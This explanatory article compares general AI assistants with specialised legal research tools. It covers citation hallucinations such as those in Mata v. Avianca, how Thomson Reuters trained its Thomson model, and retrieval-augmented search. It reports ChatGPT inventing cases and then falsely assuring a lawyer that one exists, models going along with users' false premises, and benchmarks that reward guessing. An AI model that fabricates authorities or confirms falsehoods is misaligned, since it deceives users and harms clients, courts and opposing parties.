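# General-purpose AI assistants and specialised legal research tools: how their risks differ for lawyers

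## What separates a general AI assistant from a legal research tool?

Lawyers use two kinds of artificial intelligence for research and drafting. General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are chat products for any subject. Legal research tools, such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel on Westlaw and LexisNexis's Lexis+ with Protégé, answer legal questions from a publisher's collection of cases and statutes. Both run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Both make mistakes, but they differ in how many they make, what kind, and how likely a lawyer is to spot them.

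The best-known failure happened in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims from international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine".

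In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reviewed the ChatGPT history of a lawyer named Schwartz, who had first told ChatGPT to argue the point, then asked for supporting case law, then asked for more. Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist. Avianca's lawyers said within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz could not find one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, either, but when the court demanded copies, his colleague Peter LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he punished the lawyers for filing without checking and then standing by the fake cases. He ordered them to pay $5,000 and write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion, as the ABA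 Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a count that Hicks (2026) cites in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

### How a model comes to invent a case

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across its training material. In *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, Johnston describes the result as "parametric memory", meaning facts and patterns that are spread across the parameters and can't be reliably traced to a particular source. The model does not keep a collection of judicial opinions. To write, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it and repeats.

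*Varghese* was cited as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), meaning volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, page 1339, a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. Briefs all use this same form, so a model reproduces it easily. But which case appears at a given volume and page is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer it from patterns in language. If the model did not learn the fact in training, the most probable continuation is still a plausible party name, a volume number in the right range and a court that hears such cases. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* adds that the formatting is often better than most junior lawyers manage.

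Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this on a mathematical footing. They turn a model into a sorter, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability and rejects it otherwise, and run the sorter on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Then they prove that, apart from small correction terms,

(rate of errors when writing) ≥ 2 × (rate of errors when sorting).

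Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which make right spellings easy to tell from wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that cannot tell a right birthday from a wrong one will also write wrong ones, even if every document in its training data was accurate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model fresh from that training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

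General AI assistants are less prone to inventing case citations than birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) finds no statistical reason why training should lead a model to invent facts that recur in the training text, and gives references to publications as an example. Landmark Supreme Court cases recur constantly, but an unpublished trial-court order may appear once or never, so one would expect more invention about such obscure rulings. A lawyer with an unusual question, such as whether bankruptcy extends a treaty's time limit, ends up looking for these rulings.

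Later training could make a model say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on these tests therefore also train them to guess.

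Schwartz made things worse by assuming in his prompts that helpful cases existed. Language models tend to go along with a user's mistaken assumptions, which researchers call sycophancy, and products for lawyers can do this too. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported in 2024 that Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, and explained the dissent by her views on international copyright. However, the legal products tested mostly handled false premises well.

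### What legal research has to deliver

An authority cited in court must exist, still be good law, and support the point for which the lawyer cites it. It should also bind the court hearing the case, or the lawyer should say that it doesn't.

If *Varghese* had been real, it would have come from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Castel's court is bound by the Second Circuit, so he could have found the decision persuasive or ignored it. A memo that presented it as settling the question would have misled its reader even if nothing in the memo was invented.

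It is harder to tell from an opinion whether the case is still good law, because the text stays the same when a later court overrules it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that gathers the later decisions citing a case and flags those that overruled or limited it. Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis's Shepard's both come with paid subscriptions. Their results can differ. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 289 court citations to *Mata* in Shepard's and 265 in KeyCite. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, is building an open alternative, which was still unfinished in November 2026 according to Hicks. A citator does not help with the fourth requirement, because a case that was never overruled or limited can still have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. Lawyers can only check that by reading the case.

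A language model on its own checks none of this. Everything vendors have added since 2023 is meant to supply some of those checks.

### From chatbot to legal workspace

The products on sale in late 2026 are easiest to order by what they consult before they answer.

When no search runs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer from their training without looking anything up, so the reader gets no source document to open. Schwartz used ChatGPT this way.

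With web search on, the same assistants fetch web pages before answering and can link to them, which gives the lawyer something to check. However, the open web mixes court opinions with blog posts and out-of-date summaries. The AI-written answers in ordinary search engines also belong in this category. In 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. It came from an AI response during an internet search, according to the Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

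A chatbot can also search a legal database through a connector, a link that lets it query an outside collection instead of, or as well as, the open web. Claude has had a connector to CourtListener since May 2026 (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*). It lets Claude search federal and state decisions, see which cases cite which, and check whether a citation exists, according to LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026). Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal gained access to the same database in August. Microsoft followed in October with Copilot for Legal, whose research partners include Bloomberg Law. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) counts it as the fourth such launch by a large AI company in five months.

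OpenAI's Astra for Law shows most clearly what a database adds. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, explains that OpenAI built it by adding two things to its existing GPT-6 Astra model: instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American cases, statutes, regulations and court rules. CourtListener supplies the cases. Astra for Law passed 54% of 200 legal research questions, against 38.7% for the same model with web search alone. The sources and instructions account for the gap, since the model did not change.

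CoCounsel Legal and Lexis+ with Protégé start from a collection that a legal publisher owns, keeps current and pairs with a citator. These collections are large. In October 2026 Thomson Reuters put content from more than 100 countries and territories into one CoCounsel workflow, as Neilson (2026) reported in *New CoCounsel capability puts global research into one place*. They can also take in fake cases. After Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an exhibit, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with live links to other fake cases, and removed it a few days later, according to UNC Law Library. Even when the collection is good, a model's answer can depart from the documents in front of it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work in which models relied on whether a claim had appeared in their training data instead of on the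 text supplied. In Stanford HAI's 2024 tests, earlier products from both publishers gave false or unsupported answers to between roughly a sixth and a third of the questions.

Legal workspaces such as Harvey and Legora are built around a firm's own files. A lawyer can draft, review contracts and do research in one place, using outside databases and the firm's existing documents. Harvey's deal with the court-data company PacerPro gives litigators access to their firm's past and current filings (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data*). These workspaces often run on a general model. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) lists Harvey and Legora among the customers who will be able to build on it.

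General AI assistants and legal research tools overlap. Harvey builds on OpenAI's models and also runs inside Microsoft's Copilot, while Thomson Reuters has previewed a connector that brings CoCounsel Legal into ChatGPT. To judge what a tool can get wrong, a lawyer needs to know what it searched for the particular answer, and the product's name may not show that. Johnston describes how lawyers at the large firm Morgan & Morgan faced sanctions over fake citations after one of them asked the firm's internal AI tool to add Wyoming federal case law to a motion. More recently, nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings by outside counsel for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer responsible believed that her legal AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription, but it was not, according to the commentator Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*.

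### Six kinds of error

"Hallucination" covers any answer that states something false or cites a source that does not support it. The word is too broad to help someone checking a brief much, because different checks catch different errors.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | The cited case, statute or article does not exist | *Varghese* | Looking up the citation and comparing the case name |
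| False quotation | A real source does not contain the quoted words | Language that the fake *Varghese* opinion attributed to *El Al v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court case | Comparing the quotation with the original text |
| Misstated holding | The answer misreports what a court decided | An order for a new trial, described as a final victory | Reading the opinion |
| Misgrounded answer | The answer cites a real source for something it does not say | *In re Rimstat*, a ruling on lawyer misconduct, cited on bankruptcy | Reading the opinion against the sentence that cites it |
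| Outdated law | The rule was right once and has since changed | Lexis+ AI in 2024, giving an abortion standard that the Supreme Court dropped in 2022 | A citator |
| Omission | The answer leaves out an authority, exception or argument that matters | A brief that drops a strong argument from an earlier filing | A lawyer who knows the case and the field |

Even fabrication is harder to catch than it sounds. The volume and page given for *Varghese* fall inside a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, so a lawyer who looked up the citation would have found a case and had to notice that the name didn't match. False quotations are even harder to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes invented wording that matches both the substance of the ruling and the judge's style, so a lawyer could read the surrounding opinion carefully and still miss it. The article also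 warns that names, dates or dollar amounts can change unnoticed as a document goes through several versions, a drafting error the table does not include.

Misstated holdings and misgrounded answers overlap, but they mislead different readers. A misstated holding gets a case wrong, and someone who remembers the case may catch it. A misgrounded answer, as Stanford HAI defines the term, states the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. An experienced lawyer is likely to accept the answer because the proposition is familiar, and the error may surface only when opposing counsel reads the cited case.

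Omission differs from the other errors because a document can leave something out without saying anything false. Hicks reports that in Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, and a database lookup would not catch such concessions.

### A tool's risk profile

An error rate alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a tool is, because the danger also depends on what kinds of errors the tool makes, how easily someone notices them, and who bears the loss.

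Suppose one tool errs in 30 answers out of 100, mostly by inventing cases, and the lawyer using it catches nine errors in ten, missing three. A second tool errs in only 10 answers out of 100, mostly by citing real cases that do not support the point, but the lawyer catches half of these errors and misses five. The more accurate tool therefore leaves more errors uncaught, and would leave still more if its reputation led the lawyer to check less. Different numbers could reverse the ranking, so a comparison needs both the tool's error rate and the share of errors the lawyer catches.

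The loss usually falls on more than one person. In *Mata*, the two lawyers and their firm were fined. Judge Castel also listed the time and money the other side spends exposing fake opinions, the court's time, the harm to the reputations of judges falsely named as authors, and the harm to the client, who could lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. OpenAI was not a party and paid nothing. The court dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

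## Are legal tools trained on different data?

The training data for legal tools is only partly different. These tools usually start from a general model that learned from the same broad mix of text as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and some vendors then train it further on law. For example, Thomson Reuters trained Thomson, a language model it announced in July 2026, partly on Westlaw. Thomson did better on legal tests than the model it started from, but its citations were still not safe to use unchecked.

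### How law gets into a model

Legal text can enter a model's training at three stages. In the first, pre-training, a developer has an untrained model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. That collection may include court opinions, statutes and law-firm articles. Pre-training is so expensive that legal vendors generally build on someone else's model. They can pay to use one that a company such as OpenAI runs, or they can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters for others to run and change. Either way, the vendor starts with a model trained on whatever legal text the original developer happened to include. In the technical report *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) concede that they had no control over that data.

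The second stage is further training on a legal collection. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but now from cases, statutes and practice guides, some of which never appear on the open web. This training can damage earlier skills because it adjusts the same parameters that store what the model has already learned. In *How we built Thomson* (2026), Kardos-Nyheim cites research showing that the ability to follow instructions declines most. A lawyer would notice this decline when a memo ignores the firm's format or covers a jurisdiction the lawyer had excluded.

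In the third stage, people or other models judge the model's answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. At this stage, a vendor can teach professional judgement as well as legal text. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. Lawyers negotiate indemnities hard in most commercial agreements, but in a confidentiality agreement they almost never matter much. A model trained only on doctrine could flag indemnities as equally urgent in both, so Thomson Reuters brought in lawyers who had recently worked in commercial practice to teach it the difference.

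When a tool searches a database to answer a question, it adds the documents it finds to the model's input. This is not training, because the model's parameters don't change.

### Which models the products run on

In CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters uses its own model, Thomson, where it sees the clearest advantage and other companies' models elsewhere. It did not name the other models in its August launch announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Administrators can replace Thomson with another model in the feature that uses it by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026).

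Harvey builds on OpenAI's models, but in August 2026 it also introduced Tenet, its own model for long legal assignments. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open systems for AI search, Harvey worked with researchers at Fireworks to create Tenet by tuning Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for legal work.

A lawyer can therefore learn little about a product's training from its name. Two features of CoCounsel may rely on models with different training histories, and a firm's administrator can change one of those models. Someone choosing Lexis+ with Protégé should ask LexisNexis which model handles each task and whether anyone has trained it further on Lexis content.

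### How Thomson Reuters trained Thomson

Thomson began as Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chen and colleagues name Qwen3.5, but Thomson Reuters called it only "a strong open-source foundation" in the launch announcement, as The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* pointed out.

A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London first changed how the model handles politically contested subjects. According to Imperial's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, the researchers found patterns of internal activity that accompanied unwanted behaviour and adjusted the model's parameters to weaken those patterns. They called the result Snowdon. The change seems to have reduced the model's legal ability, since the score on a legal benchmark from Harvey fell from 70.6% for Qwen to 56.3% for Snowdon.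 Some of Thomson's later gain over Snowdon therefore only made up for this drop.

The team then built the legal collection, selecting and preparing 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text. About a third of the final mix was proprietary documents, a third was versions of such documents rewritten by other models, and a third was general material to preserve the model's earlier skills. The proprietary sources included Westlaw, the practice guides in Practical Law, the tax service Checkpoint and Reuters news. Thomson Reuters had used less than 10% of its content by the launch. The model was therefore trained on a selection from Westlaw, some of it paraphrased.

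Even with general material in the mix, the training wore away skills that Qwen already had. The researchers repaired this by averaging the newly trained model with the one they had before:

merged parameters = α × (newly trained parameters) + (1 − α) × (earlier parameters).

The best results came from training intensively on the new text and then choosing a fairly low α, which keeps less of the newly trained model. After the same amount of later tuning, a model built this way scored higher on both legal and general tests than one that had not been trained on the legal collection. However, the procedure paraphrases documents and then averages away part of what the model learned from them, so it is poorly suited to preserving the exact page on which a case begins.

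In the final stage, the team made training exercises from documents. A model wrote a question that could be answered from a given passage. Several models then answered it without access to the passage, and a judge model with access picked the better answer for Thomson to learn from. Lawyers also wrote grading rubrics for hard research questions. Kardos-Nyheim describes a good answer to such a question as one that might need fifteen components, while a plausible but incomplete one has nine.

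Experts can disagree about how to grade the same answer. Kardos-Nyheim cites LEXam, a set of law-school exam questions on which three experts' scores for the same answers differed by nearly two points out of ten on average. A model trained on such scores without adjustment learns a mix of standards that none of the graders holds. To limit this, Thomson Reuters tightened its rubrics and kept measuring how closely graders agreed.

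The team also trained directly on citations. In one exercise, software checked whether each cited authority existed in a database. In another, a judge model compared each claim with the source cited beside it. The score was 1 for a fully supported claim, 0.5 for a partly supported one, 0.1 for a claim with no citation, 0.05 for one with an irrelevant citation, and 0 for one that its source contradicted.

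During this training, the share of claims that the smaller version of Thomson made without a citation fell from about 13% to 1%, and the share that their sources fully supported rose from 47% to 65%. But irrelevant citations fell only from about 19% to 14%, and the share of claims that the cited source contradicted was almost the same at the end as at the start. The model learned to add citations faster than it learned to choose the right ones, which matters because a lawyer is more likely to check a claim with no citation than one with a citation that doesn't support it.

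All this cost about $40 million, including staff and research that Thomson Reuters can reuse. The computing for the large model's final training run cost less than $450,000. At that price, more legal vendors will probably try it.

### What the training gained

*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) reported the first scores on July 31. The table shows its legal results as percentages, alongside Qwen3.5's scores from Chen and colleagues for comparison.

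| | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5 (starting point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 82.3 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| PrBench Legal Hard | 35.2 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 85.7 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 55.5 | 70.6 |
| Test setting | Extra computing per answer | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on |

LegalBench has 162 kinds of task, such as spotting a legal issue or applying a rule. PrBench Legal Hard contains difficult professional questions written by experts, and graders mark the answers against a rubric. Harvey's benchmark tests agents, which are models that work through an assignment in many steps. None of the three scores measures how often a model fabricates legal authorities.

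The models were not tested under equal conditions. Opus and Gemini worked through each problem before answering, but GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off. Thomson used extra computing to draft several answers and combine them into one. Chen and colleagues later ran the models under more equal conditions, with one attempt each. Thomson's score on PrBench Legal Hard dropped to 31.6%, against 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 31.3% for GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model in that comparison. Its lead over Opus shrank from 3.7 points to 0.1. Thomson's other two scores did not change. Even so, Thomson Reuters' product page, *Meet Thomson*, advertises the earlier, higher PrBench score as first place on "the hardest legal benchmark".

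The comparison with Qwen is more informative because it shows how much the whole training programme improved one model. Its average score across seven public legal benchmarks rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. The largest gains, about 15 points each, were on a test of contract review and on Harvey's benchmark. These scores do not separate the effect of Westlaw's text from that of the later tuning, which included exercises in legal analysis and drafting. Thomson Reuters argues that its training produces gains that access to the right content does not. That may be true for Qwen, but Opus 4.8 came within about a point of Thomson on all three benchmarks in the single-attempt tests without Thomson Reuters' training programme, so a general developer can evidently reach the same level in another way.

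Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that such benchmarks leave out a large part of lawyers' work, because the questions come with the relevant facts already sorted and the clutter removed. They think the scores are a reasonable guide when a lawyer prepares the question, but a poor one when someone without a lawyer does.

Outside testers have so far given Thomson measured praise. Samuel Dahan, who directs a legal AI laboratory at Queen's University in Canada, found its citations "generally competitive with leading frontier models" on Canadian employment law. Thomson Reuters quotes him in its launch announcement. This is a good result for a model without a Canadian setting, but it does not put Thomson ahead of the frontier models.

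CoCounsel first used Thomson, Thomson Reuters' own model, for document review rather than legal research. Thomson became the default model for Tabular Analysis, which reviews up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions, for example to find the termination clause in every contract a client has signed. Thomson Reuters' release notes of September 8, *CoCounsel Legal* (2026), list analysis with the company's own model among August's changes. The company planned to extend the model to more legal and tax products over the following year and does not sell it separately. The model that answers a lawyer's research question in CoCounsel may therefore not have been trained on Westlaw.

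### Why a trained model still gets citations wrong

A model reproduces some kinds of law much more accurately than others. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions under three kinds of prompt, which produced 189 answers. A law graduate checked every reference to a statute or a precedent. Of 441 references to precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of 2,575 references to laws (14.8%). False references included real sources that the model misquoted and sources that do not exist.

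As with invented American cases, rarity is the likely cause, because legal writing often cites the same few codes but seldom cites any one precedent. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models on sale in late 2026. The difference between statutes and precedents is more likely to hold for newer models, because it follows from how often each appears in text.

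In this study, the model with better legal reasoning gave a larger share of false references. Given only the question, o3 scored 29.8 out of 100 with the expert graders and GPT-4o scored 16.2. But o3 also cited far more law, and 34.7% of its references were false, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o. When prompts included the text of the relevant statutes, the share of false references was lower than with prompts that contained only sample answers. It fell from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o.

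Earlier American results were worse. Lou and Shin recount that Dahl and colleagues asked public models about federal court cases in 2024 and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. People still cite those figures in arguments about legal AI, but the models tested are now several generations old.

The evidence from Thomson suggests that training on a publisher's own collection would not close the gap by itself. When Chen and colleagues gave Thomson and the original Qwen the same research tools, Thomson covered more of what a good answer needed, but Qwen scored slightly higher on whether its citations supported its claims (0.85 against 0.83). They also acknowledge that the machine-written paraphrases used in training can contain hallucinations, and they plan to work on this in the next round.

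Access to legal databases made a clearer difference. In a blind comparison of two versions of the Thomson system that used the same trained model, legal experts preferred the full version on 57% of legal questions and the version without its legal databases on 24%.

A model's training data also ends at a fixed date. Thomson's final training run took three weeks, so even a publisher that retrained continuously would always be behind the newest decisions. Adding a new ruling to the training data does not remove older documents, thousands of which may still state the rule that the court has just abandoned.

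A model that can identify an overruled case may still rely on it. One of Thomson Reuters' internal tests checks whether a model will refuse to build an argument on an overruled precedent when the user directly tells it to. Another checks whether the model recognises that a question lacks necessary facts. Thomson averaged 60.3% across the two tests, below both Qwen (66.7%) and Opus 4.8 (78.2%). It scored higher than either on the missing-facts test, so its low average comes from the test on overruled precedents. Its legal training left it more likely than the original Qwen to rely on such precedents when a user insisted.

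### Who controls the editorial content

American judges' opinions are free for anyone to copy, so any developer can train on them. But a publisher owns the material its editors add. On Westlaw, this includes headnotes, which are attorney-editors' short summaries of the points of law in a case. A long-running lawsuit will help decide whether a competitor may train on headnotes without permission.

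Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, used memos containing Westlaw headnotes to train an AI search engine for case law. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued for copyright infringement. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, partly because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw (Legal Tech Monitor, *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights*, 2025). The decision was the first by an American court on whether fair use covers AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

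Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* sets out the two questions in the appeal. The first is whether copyright protects a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding. The second is whether fair use covers training on headnotes when the finished product does not reproduce them. A win for Ross on the first question would weaken publishers' claims to their headnotes generally. If Ross won only on the second, the headnotes would still be protected by copyright, but training on them in this way would be allowed.

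At the hearing on June 11, 2026, the judges spent much of their time on fair use, particularly on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw, as Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. Ross relied on an April decision in which the same court found that a website was probably entitled to republish building standards that governments had written into law. In *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Sterne Kessler doubts that this precedent will be enough for Ross to win. The owner of the standards had failed to prove that it lost business, whereas Thomson Reuters seemed better placed to show harm, and Ross conceded that to a user the two products were "at some level" the same. The appeal was still undecided in the summer of 2026, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether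 Training an AI Model*.

The ruling may not resolve much about ChatGPT or Claude. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's tool did not generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the large AI companies compete with the authors suing them. The effect on legal research is clearer. If Bibas's decision stands, rivals will need a licence from Thomson Reuters to train research tools on its headnotes. If Ross wins, copyright will be a weaker barrier, but rivals will still need lawful access to the headnotes, which Thomson Reuters could restrict through its subscription contracts.

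## How does searching a legal database change the answer?

Searching a legal database first gives the model real documents to write from, which the lawyer can then check. This makes invented cases less likely, but the search can miss the right case, and the model can still make claims the documents don't support. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight such systems and found that 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law.

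The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model writes its answer from the results. Johnston recounts that Facebook researchers described it in 2020, with Wikipedia as the collection. Legal products use cases, statutes and practice guides instead.

### One question, step by step

Schwartz's question in *Mata*, for example, was whether an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention. The treaty gives passengers two years, after which the right to damages "shall be extinguished". A lawyer in Manhattan would want to find *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines*, in which the Second Circuit held in 1998 that local rules for pausing deadlines could not extend the same two-year limit in an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention. The lawyer would also need the section of the federal bankruptcy code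 that extends some deadlines for suing a bankrupt company, and any ruling on whether it applies to the treaty's limit.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used passages of 600 tokens. Each repeated the last 120 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage would usually appear whole in the next. With these settings, a 10,000-token opinion becomes about 21 passages.

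Splitting documents into passages can itself cause problems. A paragraph from a dissent looks like a ruling without its heading, and a rule can be separated from its exception. In the civil code that Das and colleagues used, the articles were so short that one passage often contained several, both relevant and irrelevant.

The software then indexes the passages so that it can compare them quickly with a question. One common method, BM25, scores the words they share. For each word in the question, it adds this amount to a passage's score:

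rarity × count × (k + 1) ÷ [count + k × (1 − b + b × passage length ÷ average length)]

Rarity is higher for words that appear in few passages, and count is the number of times the word appears in the passage being scored. The designer chooses k and b, often 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, a word in a passage of average length adds 1.0 times its rarity to the score if it appears once, about 1.4 times if it appears twice and about 2.0 times if it appears ten times. Each repetition therefore adds less than the one before. Long passages also get no advantage just for containing more words.

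BM25 works well when the lawyer and the court use the same terms. But *Fishman* came out the year before countries signed the Montreal Convention, so the opinion cannot mention it. A search for "Montreal Convention" and "bankruptcy" would rank the case low. A lawyer who typed "suspend" could also miss opinions that use the usual legal term, "toll".

Embeddings deal with this problem by comparing meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one list for the question (q) and one for each passage (p), then measures the angle between them:

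cosine similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here, q · p is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. If the question were (3, 4) and a passage on pausing treaty deadlines were (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

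An embedding search could find *Fishman* without the treaty's name. It could also return an opinion from Florida as readily as one from New York, since both discuss the same subject. For the same reason, two passages that reach opposite conclusions on whether a deadline can be extended may score almost the same.

BM25 did clearly better on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The passages it found supported 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, against 65% to 67% for the embedding search. Das and colleagues conclude that keyword search won in both languages they tested, but their French results do not show this consistently. On the civil code, the embedding search found about 80% of the points whichever model wrote the answer, while BM25's figure ranged from 65% with two small open-weight models to 91% with GPT-5. The model that writes the answer should not affect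 what the search finds. Something else probably differed between those runs, so the French comparison is hard to rely on.

Next, the software ranks the passages and gives the highest-ranked ones to the model. Das and colleagues used the top ten, about 6,000 tokens. If *Fishman* ranks eleventh, the model doesn't receive it. Many products combine keyword and embedding scores, and some let the lawyer restrict the search to chosen courts. Without that restriction, a ruling that isn't binding in Manhattan can take one of the ten places.

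The model then writes from the question, its instructions and the ten passages, but it can also add things it learned in training. For example, it might correctly report that *Fishman* refused to extend the limit, then add that bankruptcy is an exception, because exceptions often follow rules in legal writing. The citation to *Fishman* would be real, but the claim about bankruptcy would have no source.

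Links let a reader open the cited passage, but they do not show that it supports the sentence. *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026), by Thomson Reuters' head of litigation products, describes two further aids in CoCounsel Legal. A "citation ledger" records every source the tool draws on and confirms that the tool opened and read it. A function called Verify, added in February 2026, sets each assertion in a research report beside the relevant passages. Verify should be more useful than the ledger against misgrounded answers, because a tool can open a case and still misreport it.

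According to Colbert, CoCounsel consults the citator KeyCite throughout its research. KeyCite flags, among other things, cases that a later court overruled in part. If a tool instead checks only the finished text, a flag on one case can undermine an argument that the model has already built on it. Someone also has to work out whether the answer relies on the overruled part.

### The same question from memory and from the open web

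A model answering from memory may well get the general rule right, since many texts say that courts enforce the two-year limit strictly. But it could easily invent a ruling on whether bankruptcy pauses that limit, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*.

With web search, the assistant follows roughly the same steps as a legal product, but it searches the open web instead of a legal database. The treaty's text and many opinions are online, but law-firm articles and news stories often rank higher because they answer the question in everyday words. A search on this question will probably also return coverage of *Mata* that names *Varghese*. A reliable model would treat those pages as a warning, but a less reliable one could repeat the case name and supposed holding without saying that both were fake.

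A web search can find a later decision that overruled a case, but the page containing the earlier opinion need not mention that decision, so the AI assistant has to search for it separately. Colbert, who works for a company that sells an alternative to tools built on web content, overstates the problem by arguing that such tools cannot determine whether a case is still good law or a statute has changed.

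### How often do answers go beyond their sources?

Das and colleagues built their eight systems by combining two search methods (BM25 and embeddings) with four models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B). They asked 317 questions, 149 in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. None of the eight systems is a commercial legal product, and all four models are older than those on sale in late 2026, so the results are most useful for seeing how this kind of system fails.

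The researchers used software to divide each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. A claim counted as unsupported if neither the reference answer nor the passages the search found backed it up. GPT-5 with BM25 did best on the civil code, where 8.3% of its answers had at least one unsupported claim. Llama with embeddings did worst on the GDPR, at 48.3%. Across the systems, answers with unsupported claims most often had just one.

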